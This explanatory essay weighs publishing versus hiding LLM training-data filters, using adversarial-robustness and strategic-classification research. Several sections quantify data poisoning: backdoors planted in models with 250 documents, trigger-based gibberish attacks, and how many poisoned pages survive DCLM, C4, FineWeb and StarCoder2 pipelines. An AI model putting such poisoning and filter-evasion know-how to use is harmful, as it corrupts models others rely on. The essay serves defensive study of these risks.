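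Suppose, using invented figures, that eight good hackers and two bad ones, all equally skilled, examine an open system. There is a 20% chance that a bad hacker finds the flaw first. If the effort of examining a closed version deters seven of the good hackers but neither of the bad ones, the chance rises to 67%. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a good hacker is more likely to find the flaw first in an open system than in a closed one, and a bad hacker is less likely to.

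The result depends on several conditions that may not hold for data filters. Park and Park calculate that if five hackers are expected to examine a system, the chance that none do is about 0.7%. By the same formula, the chance is 61% if the expected number is 0.5. Many academics might examine a quality filter, but few people could safely test a hazardous-content filter on real hazardous documents. The proof also requires that at least some good hackers can examine open systems at no cost. Accidental discoveries would meet this condition, but testing a filter systematically takes time and computing power. Reporting a flaw also protects people only if the developer fixes it, which could mean filtering a corpus again and retraining a model.

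### Can any part of a filter serve as a key?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning systems, allows a defender to keep a small secret under two conditions. The defender must be able to generate a new one efficiently after a leak, and an attacker must not be able to extract any information about it by querying the system. The guide's example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to a classifier's output, because an attacker could recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A fastText filter's weights have a similar weakness, since its scores reveal the number it assigns to each word.

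Felten's point about guessing adds another condition. Shannon's theory suggests that a replacement secret should be unrelated to the old one. The table applies the resulting tests to four parts of a filter.

| Part of the filter | Hard to guess from public facts? | Absent from normal output? | Cheap to replace with an unrelated one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers are, but most verdicts are not if the recipe is known | No | Cheap to replace, but not with an unrelated set |
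| Threshold | No | No | Cheap to change, but the ranking stays the same |
| Training examples | Yes, if the collection is private | Mostly, but a copier can do without them | No |
| Rating prompt | The wording is, but the criteria may not be | The wording is, but the criteria may show | Cheap to write, but costly to apply and probably related |

An outsider can closely reproduce the filter without its weights, although the weights look most like a key because they are a long list of numbers that nobody could guess. Someone with the full recipe can train a filter that differs from the developer's only about as much as two of the developer's own training runs differ from each other, and someone with enough scored documents can do so without the recipe.

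A threshold is a single number, and a published keep rate may reveal it. Someone using a copy of the filter may not need to know it exactly. If the developer lowers the keep rate from 10% to 8%, the filter drops only the 2% of the pool that scored just above the old threshold, and a page in the top 1% passes at either rate.

Private training examples are harder to guess, so a developer that publishes only a vague description could protect its filter reasonably well by hiding them. But once outsiders can see the filter's scores or many of its decisions, they can copy its behaviour without knowing the examples. Good examples are also hard to replace, since other sets may work much less well, as DCLM's results suggest. A developer that changed its examples after every leak would need a supply of different sets that all worked about as well.

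The developer could rewrite a rating prompt quickly, but would then have to rate a large sample of pages again and retrain the classifier. The new prompt would probably use similar criteria, because the developer would still want the same kind of text. An outsider who knew the filter's purpose could guess many of the criteria without guessing the wording.

GPT-3's random keep rule comes closer to using a real key. Carlini and colleagues accept randomness as a legitimate secret if the defender generates it anew each time and the attacker is allowed to know its distribution. OpenAI's rule drew a new random number for every page, so someone with the filter's leaked weights still couldn't be sure whether a particular page was kept, but could estimate what share of similar pages were. The rule would work badly in a filter for hazardous content, where every dangerous page kept at random is a failure.

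Several researchers have added keys to classifiers. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, designed a defence in which the attacker may know the architecture and training data and observe the outputs, but does not know the contents of one secret block. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses a secret key to alter each image before the classifier processes it, and replacing the key means retraining the classifier. In *The Taboo Trap* (2018), a detector monitors activity inside a neural network, and a key could determine which activity it checks. The defender would change the key in response to attacks.

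It isn't clear how to do the same for a text filter. A developer could secretly choose the hash function that assigns word pairs to slots in fastText, but this would change only which pairs share a slot, so most of the filter's verdicts would probably stay the same. To change many verdicts, the key would have to change which features of the text the filter uses, and some choices of features would surely work worse than others.

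### Why a retrained filter is not a fresh key

After two correspondents replace a cipher's key with a new random one, the old key doesn't help anyone read their new messages. Replacing a filter would work the same way only if knowing whether the old filter kept a page didn't help predict whether the new one would. With a keep rate of 10%, a page that the old filter kept would then have a 10% chance of passing the new one. But if two runs of the same recipe keep 95% of the same pages, that page has a 95% chance of passing.

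When a filter's task has a clear right answer, retraining cannot produce an accurate new filter whose verdicts are unrelated to those of an accurate old one. If the old and new filters each catch 95% of hazardous documents, each misses 5%, so at least 90% of the documents are caught by both, even if the filters never miss the same one.

The old and new filters can still make different mistakes, and a manipulator wants to know about those mistakes. If the two filters' misses were independent, a document that got past the old filter would have only a 5% chance of getting past the new one, so retraining would be useful. But if four-fifths of the old filter's misses came from gaps in the training examples that the new filter shares, the new one would miss at least 80% of the same documents. Changing the random seed would not fix this, though new examples or a different type of model might. A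 developer can check how much the misses overlap by running the new filter on documents that the old one missed.

Quality filters leave more room for unrelated replacements because there is no agreed list of good pages. In Nvidia's comparison, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers selected few of the same pages but produced similarly good models, so they are closer to two separate keys than two runs of one recipe would be. But people had to design and test each classifier, and a developer can't generate another automatically. Five or ten such filters would also be a very small set of keys, especially if their recipes were public.

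### Testing a filter as if attackers knew it

People often use Kerckhoffs' principle to argue that developers should test a defence as if the attacker knew how it worked, and also that they should publish the defence. These are separate claims, and a developer can accept the first but reject the second.

Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should test a defence against an attacker who knows its inner workings, apart from any small secret that meets their conditions. A defence that resists such an attacker should also resist one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow. They consider tests against attackers unaware of the defence to be of very little use. Many proposed defences seemed to work until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

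They also explain why random testing is not enough. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. An attacker searches for the failures, so random tests may greatly understate the danger. A hazardous-content filter could do very well on a random sample of web pages and still let through the few documents that matter most.

"Full knowledge" has several parts. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) separates knowledge of the training set, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained classifier, as well as the ability to see the classifier's verdicts. Without publishing anything, a developer could give one group of internal testers only the recipe and another group the weights as well. If only the second group can find hazardous documents that pass the filter, keeping the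 weights secret provides real protection, but a leak would be serious. If both groups succeed equally often, hiding the weights adds little.

The argument for publishing has to rest on other benefits, mainly outside scrutiny and public trust. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) supports the older rule of "open design", that the design of a security mechanism should not be secret. It cites defences that hid the gradients attackers use to find changes to an input that will fool a classifier. Attackers found other ways to fool the classifiers. This shows that concealment was a weak defence, but not that publishing the defences would have made them stronger.

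Publishing a filter does not guarantee that it has been properly tested. Li and colleagues released DCLM's filter to support research on training data, not because they had shown that it could withstand manipulation. A company might test a private filter thoroughly, but outsiders would have to take its word for the result. Hall and colleagues describe intermediate arrangements, such as hiring outside auditors and promising in advance to release their report. Researchers who find a flaw can also report it privately before publishing, which gives the developer time to fix it. Similarly, a company could let auditors examine a hazardous-content filter and publish its error rates without releasing the weights.

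### Filters that OpenAI has published

OpenAI keeps many details of its training data private, but it has released one filter in full. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that finds personal information and passwords in text. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. Its licence lets anyone use it commercially or adapt it. It labels spans of text in eight categories, such as private names, addresses and account numbers, so that a developer can remove them and keep the rest of the document. Its intended uses include preparing text for model training.

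They say they released it because tools for protecting privacy should be "easier to inspect, run, adapt, and improve". They also want feedback from researchers. The card lists kinds of mistakes the model can make, including missing uncommon names and unfamiliar types of password, and includes a warning not to treat the model as a guarantee of anonymity or safety. Users can retrain the model or adjust the balance between missing private details and removing harmless text, so an outsider can't learn from the published weights exactly how a particular developer has set up its own version.

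Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, another OpenAI paper, describe a filter that needs no specially trained classifier. A publicly available language model measures how surprising each short run of tokens is:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

where n is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to a token before seeing it. If every token in a familiar line of code has a probability of 0.5, then L is about 0.7. If every token in a random password has a probability of 0.001, L is about 6.9. With a threshold of 4, the method would mask the password during training and leave the code alone. (The probabilities and threshold are invented.)

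Tyagi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code containing artificial private details, then gave it the beginning of each detail and sampled 128 continuations. Without masking, they recovered 66.3% of the details at least approximately. With the strongest masking, they recovered 2.3%, and the model still did well on coding tasks. OpenAI's Privacy Filter did little to reduce this risk in the same test, although it was better than Surprise Masking at finding passwords and other personal information in datasets meant for release. The paper is a useful example of researchers finding weaknesses in a published filter, but it isn't independent, because four of its five authors also worked on Privacy Filter.

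A public reference model is recommended because a model trained on the private content might predict that content too well. But outsiders can use a public model to calculate the same scores, so the developer can hide only the threshold and a few other settings.

Surprise Masking also did well at detecting useless code inserted to manipulate a model. It scored 0.639 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a published score of 0.240 for an earlier method on the original version of the test. But Tyagi and colleagues reconstructed the inserted code from the earlier method's published procedure. By the standard Carlini and colleagues set, the test doesn't show how well Surprise Masking would detect code designed to evade it.

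Privacy filters may be unusually safe to publish because few people want to defeat them. Someone whose phone number appears on a web page generally doesn't want it in a language model, and a password left in code usually got there by accident. A published copy mostly helps people who want the filter to work. But people who want to plant propaganda or dangerous instructions in training data have a reason to study the filters that would stop them, so we can infer little from OpenAI's openness about privacy about whether it could safely publish a hazardous-content filter.

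## How much protection secrecy buys

A developer that has tested its filter against fully informed attackers may still want to hide it, since an attacker who has to guess will waste some effort. A simple ratio measures that waste. Suppose someone wants altered documents to end up in a training set. Let a be the share of their documents that pass when they have the true filter, and b the share that pass when they have only a surrogate, or nothing. The protection from secrecy is

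R = a / b.

If R is 1, secrecy makes no difference. If R is 10, an attacker without the filter has to publish ten times as many documents as an attacker with it to get the same number through. Since a can't be more than 1, R can't be more than 1/b. Measuring how often uninformed documents pass a filter therefore gives an upper limit on how much protection secrecy provides.

### A bound for DCLM's classifier

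*Anti-AI in the Wild* tested DCLM's public classifier on text from Poison Fountain, a service that website owners can use to feed AI crawlers text and code containing deliberate errors. In August 2026, the researchers collected 968 of the service's text documents and scored them with the classifier alone, without the rest of the pipeline. The classifier put 42.6% of them above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. Most of the poisoned text imitates technical documentation, which probably looks more like the classifier's positive examples than an average web page does.

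The same paper cites a 2025 study in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off) in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The table combines these numbers with the invented pass rates for the surrogate and the second training run from earlier examples.

| What the attacker has | Share of documents that pass | Documents needed for 250 to pass | Most that the true filter could save |
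|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and documents that pass as often as real English pages | 11.2% | 2,232 | 8.9 times |
| Nothing, and documents that pass as often as Poison Fountain's | 42.6% | 587 | 2.3 times |
| A surrogate that is right about 75% of its picks | 75% | 333 | 1.3 times |
| A second run of the developer's recipe | 95% | 263 | 1.05 times |

Stealing this classifier would cut the effort of an attacker who knows nothing about it by at most a factor of about 9, or 2.3 if their text resembles Poison Fountain's. It would cut the effort of an attacker who already has the recipe by about 5%. The factor is about 9 because DCLM sets its threshold to keep the top 10% of documents. For an average page, the maximum reduction from stealing any quality filter is roughly a factor of one divided by the fraction of documents the filter keeps.

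Even a ninefold saving may not matter much when publishing is cheap. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also cites an estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public set of image-caption pairs, for about $60. If the cost grew in proportion, poisoning nine times as much data would have cost about $540.

The bound depends on several assumptions, and some of them could easily fail:

- The attacker's documents pass about as often as one of the two samples. Text that the classifier dislikes could do far worse. If only one document in a thousand passed, the bound would be 1,000.
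- Knowing the filter lets the attacker get every document through without spoiling its effect. This assumption favours the attacker, so the true saving is probably smaller.
- Documents pass or fail separately. If the attacker wrote all of them from one template, the classifier might accept or reject nearly the whole batch.
- The attacker can publish more documents to make up for the rejected ones. Someone limited to 250 would get about 28 through at the lower pass rate, and the backdoor might fail completely. For that attacker, secrecy could be decisive.
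- Backdoor documents pass as often as Poison Fountain's text, which contains false statements instead of triggers. There is some support for this. When the researchers ran three published poisoning attacks through public filters, the poisoned documents survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts.
- The measured rates are accurate. The figure of 11.2% seems to come from only about 535 English pages, so sampling error alone would allow a bound anywhere from about 7 to 12.

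The bound also assumes that the attacker needs a fixed number of documents, whatever the size of the training set. Earlier research described the requirement as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of the text. Three of the four attacks still worked after the usual training as assistants. The simplest attack, which makes a model produce gibberish when a trigger appears, needed only 0.001% of the text to be poisoned.

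If that share held for DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens, the simplest attack would take 38 million tokens, or 38,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each. An uninformed attacker would have to publish about 340,000 pages. That is still 9 times as many, but the difference is now about 300,000 pages instead of 2,000, which might deter more people. The later finding of 250 documents suggests that the number of pages needed doesn't grow in proportion to the dataset, at least for some backdoors.

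### The rest of the pipeline

Documents also have to pass the stages before the classifier. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reproduced the full DCLM pipeline, which kept one of 968 Poison Fountain documents (0.1%). If the classifier alone passes 42.6% of these documents, and its results are independent of the other stages, then knowing the classifier perfectly would raise the expected number kept from one to between two and three. Someone who knew nothing about the classifier but got every document past the earlier stages would have 412 left.

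Those earlier stages are mostly standard rules that anyone can read. One hand-written rule removed most of the Poison Fountain text that was filtered out, and it removed real technical documentation at an even higher rate. None of the pipelines removed text because it was false. Most of the removed Poison Fountain text just happened to be in a format that the rules reject, and its developer, who announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, could presumably change the format.

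The results varied widely between pipelines. The last column again gives one divided by the survival rate, the most an attacker could gain from complete knowledge of every stage.

| Poison Fountain output | Pipeline | Share that survived | Upper limit on the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | StarCoder2 | 93.6% | 1.07 times |
| Text | C4 | 50.8% | 2.0 times |
| Text | FineWeb | 13.0% | 7.7 times |
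| Text | DCLM | 0.1% | about 1,000 times |

For code there is almost nothing to gain, because the pipeline lets nearly everything in. When the researchers checked code documents by hand, they found errors in 66.5% of them before filtering and in 65.2% of those that passed the filter. The factor of 1,000 for DCLM is based on one surviving document, and the reproduction may be stricter than the original, since it kept only 0.2% of raw pages while Li and colleagues kept 1.6% of their tokens. The researchers had no access to any company's private pipeline, so these figures don't show how much such a pipeline would remove.

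An attacker also needs a crawler to visit. Common Crawl stored only 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own feed in the first half of 2026, ten of them code. It stored 495 from a site running Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in endless generated pages, and one page captured from that site in 2025 turned up in FineWeb. At 14 documents every six months, it would take nearly nine years to collect 250, and a leaked classifier wouldn't speed that up. (Other websites forward crawlers to the same feed, so the real number of captures may be higher.)

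### When hiding a classifier makes it worse

Secrecy has so far looked slightly useful to the developer, but the theory of strategic classification suggests that it can be harmful. This theory is about people who go to some trouble to change themselves in order to get a favourable decision. A loan applicant might open an extra credit card to raise their credit score without becoming more likely to repay. A lender that expects this can raise its threshold so that only people who deserve a loan can reach it without too much effort.

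That works if applicants know where the threshold is. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens when they have to guess. Let f be the lender's classifier and f̂ the applicants' estimate of it. Write err(f, f̂) for the lender's error rate when it uses f while applicants adapt to f̂. The price of opacity is

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

the extra error that the lender suffers by hiding the classifier instead of publishing it.

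Suppose applicants' scores follow a standard bell curve centred on zero, and those who score at least 0 would repay a loan. Anyone will raise their score by up to 2 points to get one, so the lender sets the threshold at 2. If it publishes the threshold, everyone between 0 and 2 moves up to 2 and nobody below 0 can reach it, so the lender approves exactly the applicants who would repay.

Now suppose the lender hides the threshold, which is 2, and applicants think it is 1.9. Applicants below 1.9 who can reach it move there and stop. Those already between 1.9 and 2 stay where they are because they think they qualify. The lender rejects both groups because they are below 2.

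| Applicants believe the threshold is | Creditworthy applicants wrongly rejected | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (the truth) | None | 0 |
| 1.9 | Everyone with a score between 0 and 2 | 47.7 percentage points |
| 2.1 | Those with a score between 0 and 0.1 | 4.0 percentage points |

The thresholds 1.9 and 2.0 disagree about only 0.6% of the original population. Yet the disagreement causes errors for nearly half of that population, because people trying to be accepted move into the range between the two thresholds, where their estimate is wrong. Ghalme and colleagues call the affected people the enlargement set. Everyone in this set is rejected when the classifier is hidden but would have been accepted if it had been public.

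Some of those rejections may be correct, so a large enlargement set doesn't always mean a positive price. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price is positive if the set's share of the population is more than twice the lender's error rate under openness. Secrecy helps the lender only where it would have wrongly accepted someone under openness, and those cases can't outnumber its total errors under openness.

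They tested the idea on simulated scores like those in the example, showing each applicant some other people's results. The price was about 0.5 when applicants saw only a few examples each. It fell to about 0.3 once they had seen about 100, then stayed there, even though their estimates had become very accurate. The example suggests that this is because many applicants will guess slightly low however small the errors are, and even a slightly low guess gets them rejected.

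Secrecy added less error on real data. Using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending website, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from and about 4 points when they had 4,096. They measured error against Prosper's own credit grades, not whether the borrowers repaid. With few examples, roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have passed if the rule were public failed when it was secret, which suggests that secrecy is hardest on people with few contacts to learn from. Secrecy can also reduce error, as it did in another simulation with scores drawn from two overlapping bell curves.

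### Repeated decisions

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, the lender chooses one classifier and keeps it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker that can change its classifier after every mistake. People can't see the current version, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, in which each version counts γ times as much as the one that came after it. For example, university applicants may remember the cut-off scores from previous years.

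Hiding the classifier then multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes, and Shao and colleagues identify two causes. The first is memory, because people keep responding to the old classifiers for a while after the decision-maker switches to a better one. If γ is 0.9 and there is a long history, it takes seven rounds for the new classifier to make up more than half of the average. The resulting increase in mistakes is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

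The second cause is that the decision-maker can't tell what features people had before they adapted. Applicants who know that the current classifier would reject them whatever they did have no reason to change, so the decision-maker sees their true features and can learn from a wrongful rejection. If they don't know, they may change anyway and end up looking the same as several other kinds of applicant. The number of mistakes can then grow in proportion to k_in, the largest number of different sets of original features that people can change to look the same.

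These worst-case results assume a decision-maker that doesn't randomise and an opponent who picks the sequence of applicants that is hardest for the decision-maker. The two factors apply under different conditions, and the memory effect is limited if the decision-maker has only a few classifiers to choose from. The model also assumes that some classifier would make no mistakes if everyone responded to it, and that the decision-maker learns the right answer after each decision, which a developer filtering web pages seldom does.

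### Does a data poisoner behave like a loan applicant?

The results on opacity depend on qualified people who want to be accepted but are rejected because they misjudge the rule. Most people who write web pages aren't trying to get their pages into a language model's training data, so hiding the filter doesn't lead them to waste effort. Many publishers want to keep their pages out. *Anti-AI in the Wild* cites figures showing that more than 28% of the most actively maintained critical sources in C4 fully restricted AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. If few people adapt to the filter, hiding it can't cause many of the errors that Ghalme and colleagues describe.

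Someone who wants to corrupt the data does adapt, but under different conditions from an applicant. An applicant has one application and must work for every point of improvement, so they stop where they think the threshold is. A poisoner can publish thousands of pages, loses little when one fails, and can aim well above the threshold, so slightly misjudging it would hardly matter.

Also, all the extra errors in the loan example are wrongful rejections, while a developer facing a poisoner fears wrongful acceptances. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) treats the two errors separately, so its model is more useful here. In that model, people have a single score and a prior belief about the threshold, and the decision-maker can disclose the threshold fully, partly or not at all.

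Hiding a given threshold provably never leads to more wrongful acceptances than publishing it. An unqualified person who passes by guessing must have reached or exceeded the true threshold, and must have thought the chance of success worth the effort. If they had known the threshold, they could have passed with certainty for the same effort or less. For limiting wrongful rejections, however, full publication is always at least as good as any alternative.

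One of their examples shows how much hiding a threshold can help. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, only people with at least 1.9 are qualified, and passing is worth the effort of raising a score by 1 point. The decision-maker uses a threshold of 2. If it publishes this, everyone above 1 moves up to 2 and passes, so 45% of its decisions are wrong. Suppose instead that it says nothing, and people think there is a 90% chance that the threshold is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Unqualified people will move no further than 1.8, because going on to 2 would take more effort than the extra 10% chance of passing is worth. Qualified people are close enough to 2 that they will make the effort, so only they pass and the decision-maker makes no mistakes.

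This success depends on people holding a specific mistaken belief, which a developer can't arrange. The general result is more relevant to data filters. It supports hiding a filter from someone who wants bad documents accepted, but it doesn't show that the benefit is large, and it assumes a one-dimensional score. For DCLM's classifier, the earlier bound suggests that the benefit is modest.

A better match for the loan applicant is a publisher that wants to be in the training data, perhaps so that chatbots will repeat its message or recommend its products. If its material is good, a hidden filter might lead it to make pointless changes or give up. With enough such publishers, data filtering could have a price of opacity too, though nobody seems to have measured one.

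### When attacks are rare and teach little

The case for secrecy is stronger if it accounts for how attackers learn. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire contrasts the security engineers' saying "there is no security through obscurity" with the military saying "loose lips sink ships". He built a model to explain when each is right. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog post about a draft, describes the model as semi-mathematical because it ranks factors as high or low without giving them numbers. In the model, hiding a defence works best when attacks are rare and the attacker learns little from each one.

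Secrecy doesn't protect a spam filter's rules for long, because spammers send millions of messages and can often find out quickly which ones arrived. By contrast, Swire gives surveillance as a case where secrecy helps the defender a great deal. A private data filter is closer to surveillance, because delays are long and tests for single pages are unreliable, so an attacker gets few attempts and learns little from each.

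This is the best argument for keeping a data filter private. Kerckhoffs' argument doesn't refute it, because his concerns how a system should perform after it leaks. But how much secrecy helps depends on what else the developer releases. If the kept documents are public, an attacker can learn from millions of the filter's decisions without attacking it. Swire's L measures only what attacks reveal, so it can be low even when the attacker learns a great deal from other evidence. Public filters are another source of evidence. A poisoner can practise on DCLM's public classifier, and if the private filter uses a similar recipe, much of that practice will carry over.

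The developer may also have trouble telling how rare attacks are, because seeing no attacks on its filter wouldn't show that there had been none. When Swire's paper appeared, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity objected that computer and physical security differ in kind, since you would know if someone stole your chair today but not necessarily if someone hacked you. Poisoning is at least as hard to notice as hacking. Zhang and colleagues found that models poisoned to produce gibberish behaved normally unless the trigger appeared, so ordinary tests would miss the problem.

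### Competitors, publishers and auditors

Developers also have competitive reasons to hide filters, apart from any concern about attackers. Swire later added this motive to his model. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises it as a choice between keeping a trade secret and gaining more from openness, as when an open standard brings a software company more business. A good quality filter is a plausible trade secret, since DCLM's substantially improved test scores without extra training compute.

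A competitor, however, has little use for the exact weights when it can build a useful filter from good positive examples or from the mix of topics and formats in a released corpus. The commercial argument therefore supports hiding the recipe and the kept documents more than the weights. It also weakens as public filters improve, because a rival can start from the best one. A company can still profit from hiding a filter that is much better than anything public, but outsiders can't check whether it has one.

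Publishing a quality filter could also make it less useful. If publishers profit from being in the training data, some will write whatever scores well. The classifier learned to recognise good pages from their wording, so its score will be a weaker measure of quality once people imitate that wording. Classifiers can mistake wording for quality even without deliberate imitation. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for ordinary FineWeb text. Keeping the weights private would slow deliberate gaming, but publishers who knew only that the filter favoured educational writing could already do much of the damage.

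Partial disclosure might be a reasonable compromise. Cohen and colleagues mention lenders who reveal which factors they ignore, and show that releasing some information about a classifier can work better than releasing all of it or none. A developer could publish its filter's error rates on different dialects, or say which features it doesn't use, without giving publishers a score to optimise.

The clearest loss from secrecy is outside audit. Researchers have found biases in public filters that would be hard to establish with a rebuilt copy of a private one. Another example is the comparison between 42.6% and 11.2%, which shows that DCLM's classifier on its own would make Poison Fountain's text about 3.8 times as common relative to real English pages. If a private classifier had the same weakness, secrecy would reduce what an attacker could gain from studying it. But the classifier would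 still favour the poisoned text, and nobody outside the company could warn the developer.

### A filter that can search

Someone could also use a hazardous-content filter to find the documents it removes. The raw crawl is public, and a classifier that scores documents by how dangerous they are can rank the most dangerous ones first. A quality filter poses almost no such risk, because its highest-scoring pages are well written or full of exam questions.

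The ratio R can also describe this risk if success means the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. Suppose, using invented figures, that one document in a thousand is hazardous and that the filter flags two in a thousand, including 95% of the hazardous ones. Then 47.5% of the flagged documents are hazardous, compared with 0.1% of the crawl, so the filter would cut the reading needed to find each hazardous document by a factor of 475. That is a far greater advantage than the factor of 9 for getting text past DCLM's classifier.

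But even without the filter, few people looking for dangerous material would read web pages at random. They could use a search engine or train a rough classifier. If 30% of the documents their classifier flagged were hazardous, the developer's filter would improve on it by a factor of only 1.6. How much protection secrecy provides depends on how good these alternatives are, and probably differs a lot between subjects. It would provide the most where recognising a dangerous document takes expertise that the searcher lacks, since the filter would supply some of it.

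Secrecy might also matter more against evasion for a hazardous-content filter than for a quality filter. An attacker could in principle gain more from knowing a better filter's mistakes. If a filter misses 5% of hazardous documents, an attacker can raise the share that gets through by a factor of at most 20, and if it misses 0.1%, by at most 1,000. The real gain could be much smaller, because a document has to remain hazardous after the changes that get it through, and a good filter may leave few ways to do that.

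Publishing the weights and publishing the training examples are separate decisions. The examples may be worse to release, because some of them are likely to be hazardous documents that experts have already found and labelled.
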